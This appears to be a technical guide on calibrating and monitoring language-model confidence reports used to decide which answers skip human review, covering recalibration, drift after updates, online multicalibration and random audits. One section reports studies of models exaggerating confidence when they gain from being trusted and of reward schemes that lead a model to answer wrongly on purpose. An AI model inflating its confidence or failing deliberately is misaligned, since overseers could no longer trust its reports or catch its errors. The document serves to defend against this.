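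Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024), in *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, trained one language model to read 20 unlabelled questions and predict the accuracy of another model's answers above each of ten confidence cutoffs. They created 20,000 training examples by mixing known subjects in random proportions, and penalised overestimates of accuracy five times as heavily as underestimates. On MMLU with PaLM2-Large, the method's cutoffs achieved 90% accuracy for 85% of the test mixtures. Cutoffs from a single accuracy curve for all subjects did so for 64% of the mixtures, and cutoffs from a curve based on the labels of the 20 questions did so for 47%.

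Those were new mixtures of subjects the method had already seen. On ten unseen domains from another dataset, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the method succeeded for 74% of mixtures and the single curve for 63%. The method therefore failed for about a quarter of the mixtures, and the overseer would not know which ones. It also covers only multiple-choice questions.

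More recent methods get their information from the model itself. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) fits a separate temperature for each MMLU subject by comparing a model with its version before fine-tuning. *BaseCal* (2026) learns a correction from the model's internal states and unlabelled questions. In its tests with Llama3.1-8B, ordinary temperature scaling had an ECE about 9 points higher on new datasets than on the dataset that supplied its labels, while BaseCal's performance held steady. An organisation that uses a model only through a provider's interface usually has neither the earlier version nor the internal states.

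All these predictions are best used as a starting point. The hierarchical prior above has the same weight as 20 answers, so once a new subject has 20 labels, its own results carry half the weight. Reviewers can supply those labels by checking the first few dozen aviation-law answers, which takes little work if the subject is rare.

### A new model version or a changed prompt

An update can make the calibration correction inaccurate while barely changing the model's accuracy, so tracking overall accuracy isn't enough. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, on its own answers for five rounds. Its accuracy on 600 multiple-choice questions fell only from 57.3% to 56.7%. But with the temperature fitted before training still in use, the model became 4.9 points overconfident, and accuracy among the fifth of answers with the highest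 confidence fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

Sumit and colleagues repaired most of the shift without labels. They chose a new temperature so that the model's probabilities over the answer options were as spread out, on average, as those of the original calibrated model on the same questions. After the model was trained with a loss function that made it underconfident, the old temperature gave an ECE of 0.147, the label-free one 0.094, and one fitted to new labels 0.091. The method relies on the assumption that the new model should be about as confident as the old one, which is reasonable when accuracy has barely changed but not when an update makes the model much better or worse. Changing the temperature also cannot, in general, restore the accuracy lost among the most confident answers.

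New releases can also change how confident a model is in its wrong answers. Cacioli looked at questions that Claude Opus 4.1 had answered wrongly with at least 70% confidence. On those that its successor, Opus 4.5, also got wrong, average confidence fell from 89.1% to 81.2%. Gemma 4 31B corrected 82.6% of Gemma 3 27B's high-confidence errors, but its 32 new errors had an average confidence of 90.8%. Confidence reports can shift even when the model name stays the same. When Cacioli reran GLM-5 after three months, its answers were right or wrong as before on 98.5% of the shared questions, but the correlation between the two sets of confidence reports was only 0.71.

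Small changes to the prompt can also change the confidence a model reports. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that equivalent ways of asking for confidence in the same answer changed the number enough to alter decisions based on a threshold. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that larger models are more stable under such rewording. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that cues about attitude in the prompt consistently raised stated confidence and could weaken its link to the model's token probabilities. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), the same partial reasoning received higher confidence, on average, when the prompt contained additional context. A small edit to a system prompt, or a longer conversation before the question, can therefore require a new calibration set.

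### Reports that respond to how people use them

Calibration sets usually come from a period when nothing depended on the model's confidence reports. Once a high report means that an answer goes out without review, anything that rewards release also rewards high reports. This can happen without any planning by the model. For example, a developer could unintentionally reward high reports by training the model further on user approval or on a low rate of escalation.

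Suppose a model reports 90% confidence on half of its answers, of which 95% are right, and 70% on the other half, of which 60% are right. A correction fitted to these answers maps 90% to 95% and 70% to 60%. With the earlier costs of 1 for a review and 5 for a released error, the overseer releases the first half and reviews the second, at an average cost of 0.625 per answer. If the model then starts to report 90% for every answer, the correction turns every report into 95%, although only 77.5% of the answers are right. The overseer releases them all, and the average cost rises to 1.125 per answer.

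Refitting the correction on new labels calibrates the reports at 77.5%. That is below the 80% threshold, so every answer goes to review at a cost of 1. Recalibration recovers only a quarter of the loss because the reports no longer separate the good answers from the bad ones.

Both frameworks assume that the language model produces confidence reports in use the same way it did in the calibration set. The hierarchical model applies the same intercept and slope to new reports, and multicalibration requires new cases to come from the same source. Neither framework can certify a language model whose reporting changes in use. A model that will report differently once decisions depend on its reports can produce the same calibration set as one that won't, and more labels from the same period would not distinguish them.

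Recent evidence suggests that a model may exaggerate its confidence when it gains from being trusted. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) analyse an AI agent that earns a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it. They prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in their two-period game. If the user took every report as honest, they would attribute a failure after a high report to bad luck, so exaggeration would not damage the agent's reputation. The authors then gave a language model the agent's role and told it the true chance of success on each task. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it would probably fail. These reports eliminated 68% of the gains from delegation, and even a user who understood the agent's incentives could not have recovered most of the loss. The experiment gave the model an explicit payoff, so it does not show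 how often deployed models behave this way.

In that game, the user at least learns the result of every delegated task. In a review scheme, the overseer may never learn whether a released answer was right, so the overseer is even less likely to detect exaggeration.

Training that rewards calibration can have side effects of its own. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) finds that a model may learn to answer wrongly on purpose because it can then be confident of being wrong. A simple reward shows how. Suppose a model gets $\lambda$ for a right answer, minus the squared error of its confidence. If it has a chance $p$ of being right and reports $p$, its expected reward is

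$$\lambda p - p(1-p) = p\,(p + \lambda - 1).$$

A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns zero, which is better than a real attempt whenever $p < 1-\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the model scores best by deliberately failing every question it has less than an even chance of getting right. With $\lambda = 1$, failing deliberately never scores better than trying.

A model's stated confidence may also be tied to its decisions without any such reward. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that stated confidence was a much better predictor of whether a model would later commit to its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was right. If confidence is tied to decisions in this way, changing the consequences of abstaining might also change the confidence that models report.

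Incentives can help when models are penalised for errors. In a pilot for *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models placed bets in a fictional currency, and about 99% of bets of 40,000 coins or more were correct. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that tests state a confidence target in their instructions and score answers so that a model benefits from attempting a question only when its confidence is above the target. For an organisation that runs a review scheme, the simplest precaution is to keep corrected confidence out of training. Fedorova and colleagues do this, so their scores don't train the model to disguise its reasoning.

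### Updating the correction as answers arrive

Online multicalibration drops the assumption that new cases resemble old ones. The algorithm gives a probability for each answer in turn, learns whether the answer was right and adjusts. After $T$ answers, its error is

$$\max_g \sum_v \left|\,\sum_{t:\,q_t = v} g(x_t)\,(q_t - Y_t)\right|,$$

where $x_t$ is what is known about answer $t$. For each group and each reported value $v$, the formula adds up the differences between probability and outcome. It then sums the sizes of these totals over all values and takes the worst group. Known algorithms keep this error to about $T^{2/3}$ for any sequence of answers, even one chosen to make them fail. The average error per answer is then about $T^{-1/3}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. That is 10 points after 1,000 answers and 1 point after a million.

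The exponent $2/3$ comes from balancing two kinds of error. An algorithm that rounds its probabilities to $m$ levels can make a total rounding error of about $T/m$. Chance adds about $\sqrt{mT}$, because each level has its own random error. The two errors are equal, at about $T^{2/3}$, when $m$ is about $T^{1/3}$.

*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that no algorithm can do substantially better in general. Its simplest example uses three groups: answers whose reported probability is well above the true one, well below it, or about right. An algorithm that moves its reports away from the true probabilities to cancel past errors builds up error in one of the first two groups, while one that reports the true probabilities builds up random error in the third. Ordinary calibration is slightly easier because moving the reports in this way can reduce the calibration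 error. For a short, fixed list of groups that depend only on the question, such as subjects, multicalibration is at most a constant factor harder than ordinary calibration.

This guarantee still holds if the model adapts its reports, but it only makes the corrected probabilities right on average over the whole period. They could still be wrong for this week's answers, and the correction cannot restore information that the reports have lost. Every answer counted also needs a label. With 100 labelled answers a week, a year gives $T = 5{,}200$ and an average error of about 6 points. For a subject that makes up 1% of answers, the general bound guarantees nothing until $T$ passes a million, because until then the whole allowed error could fall within that subject.

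### Auditing released answers at random

Reviewers label only answers below the escalation threshold. If answers given at 95% confidence become less accurate, reviewers won't notice, because they never see those answers. The overseer therefore has to check a random sample of released answers as well.

Suppose the organisation audits 100 released answers a week and raises an alarm at 10 or more errors. If accuracy is 95%, a false alarm occurs in about 3% of weeks. If accuracy falls to 90%, the error rate doubles, but the alarm goes off in only about 55% of weeks. Pooling four weeks of audits and raising the alarm at 29 or more errors in 400 answers makes the test much more sensitive.

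| Accuracy of released answers | Chance of alarm, one week | Chance of alarm, four weeks pooled |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3% | 3% |
| 93% | 16% | 45% |
| 90% | 55% | 98% |

Four separate weekly checks would have a 96% chance of catching the fall to 90% at least once, but also an 11% chance of giving a false alarm. Pooling is slower to detect a sudden fall. In the first week after the fall, three of the four pooled weeks still have the old accuracy, so the pooled alarm goes off only 23% of the time. Running both alarms catches sudden falls and slow declines, but gives somewhat more false alarms.

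Pooling audits across subjects can hide a failure in one subject indefinitely. Suppose one audited answer in 100 is on maritime law, where accuracy falls from 95% to 60%. The chance of a weekly alarm rises only from 2.8% to 4.0%. Auditing ten maritime-law answers separately, with an alarm at three or more errors, would catch this fall 83% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of about 1%. But with separate alarms for 20 subjects, each with a 3% false-alarm rate, at least one false alarm would occur in 46% of weeks. Stricter cutoffs reduce false alarms but miss more real changes.

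A count of errors also cannot tell a failed correction from harder questions with suitably lower confidence. For that, the analyst compares the errors with the number that the corrected probabilities predict:

$$z = \frac{\sum_i (q_i - Y_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i(1-q_i)}}.$$

If all 100 audited answers had a corrected confidence of 95%, ten errors give $z = 2.3$, which is fairly strong evidence of overconfidence. If their corrected confidence was 90%, ten is the expected number of errors.

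A monitoring routine could work as follows.

1. Before launch, the organisation records the model version, the prompt and the rule for extracting confidence. It also sets aside a few hundred labelled questions as a fixed test set. Any change to the recorded items, and any notice of an update from the provider, triggers a new run of this set before the old correction is used again.

2. Every week, the analyst checks what needs no labels: the share of questions in each group, the share outside all groups, and the distribution of raw reports. A rise in reports just above the threshold, without a change in the questions, calls for extra audits in that range.

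3. A random draw picks the audits after the answers have gone out, so that neither the model nor its operators can know which answers someone will check. The auditors do not see the confidence reports.

4. Protected groups get a minimum number of audits each, whatever their share of questions. For overall figures, the analyst weights the groups back to their normal shares.

5. The organisation fixes its alarm levels in advance, along with the response. After an alarm, the affected group goes to review until new labels show what has changed. If the fault lies in the whole system, all answers do.

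6. When the analyst fits the correction again, each label counts for the number of answers it represents. If reviewers labelled all 300 escalated answers and auditors labelled 100 of the 700 released ones, each audited answer counts seven times. Without these weights, the new correction would rest mostly on the answers that the old one had already flagged as doubtful.
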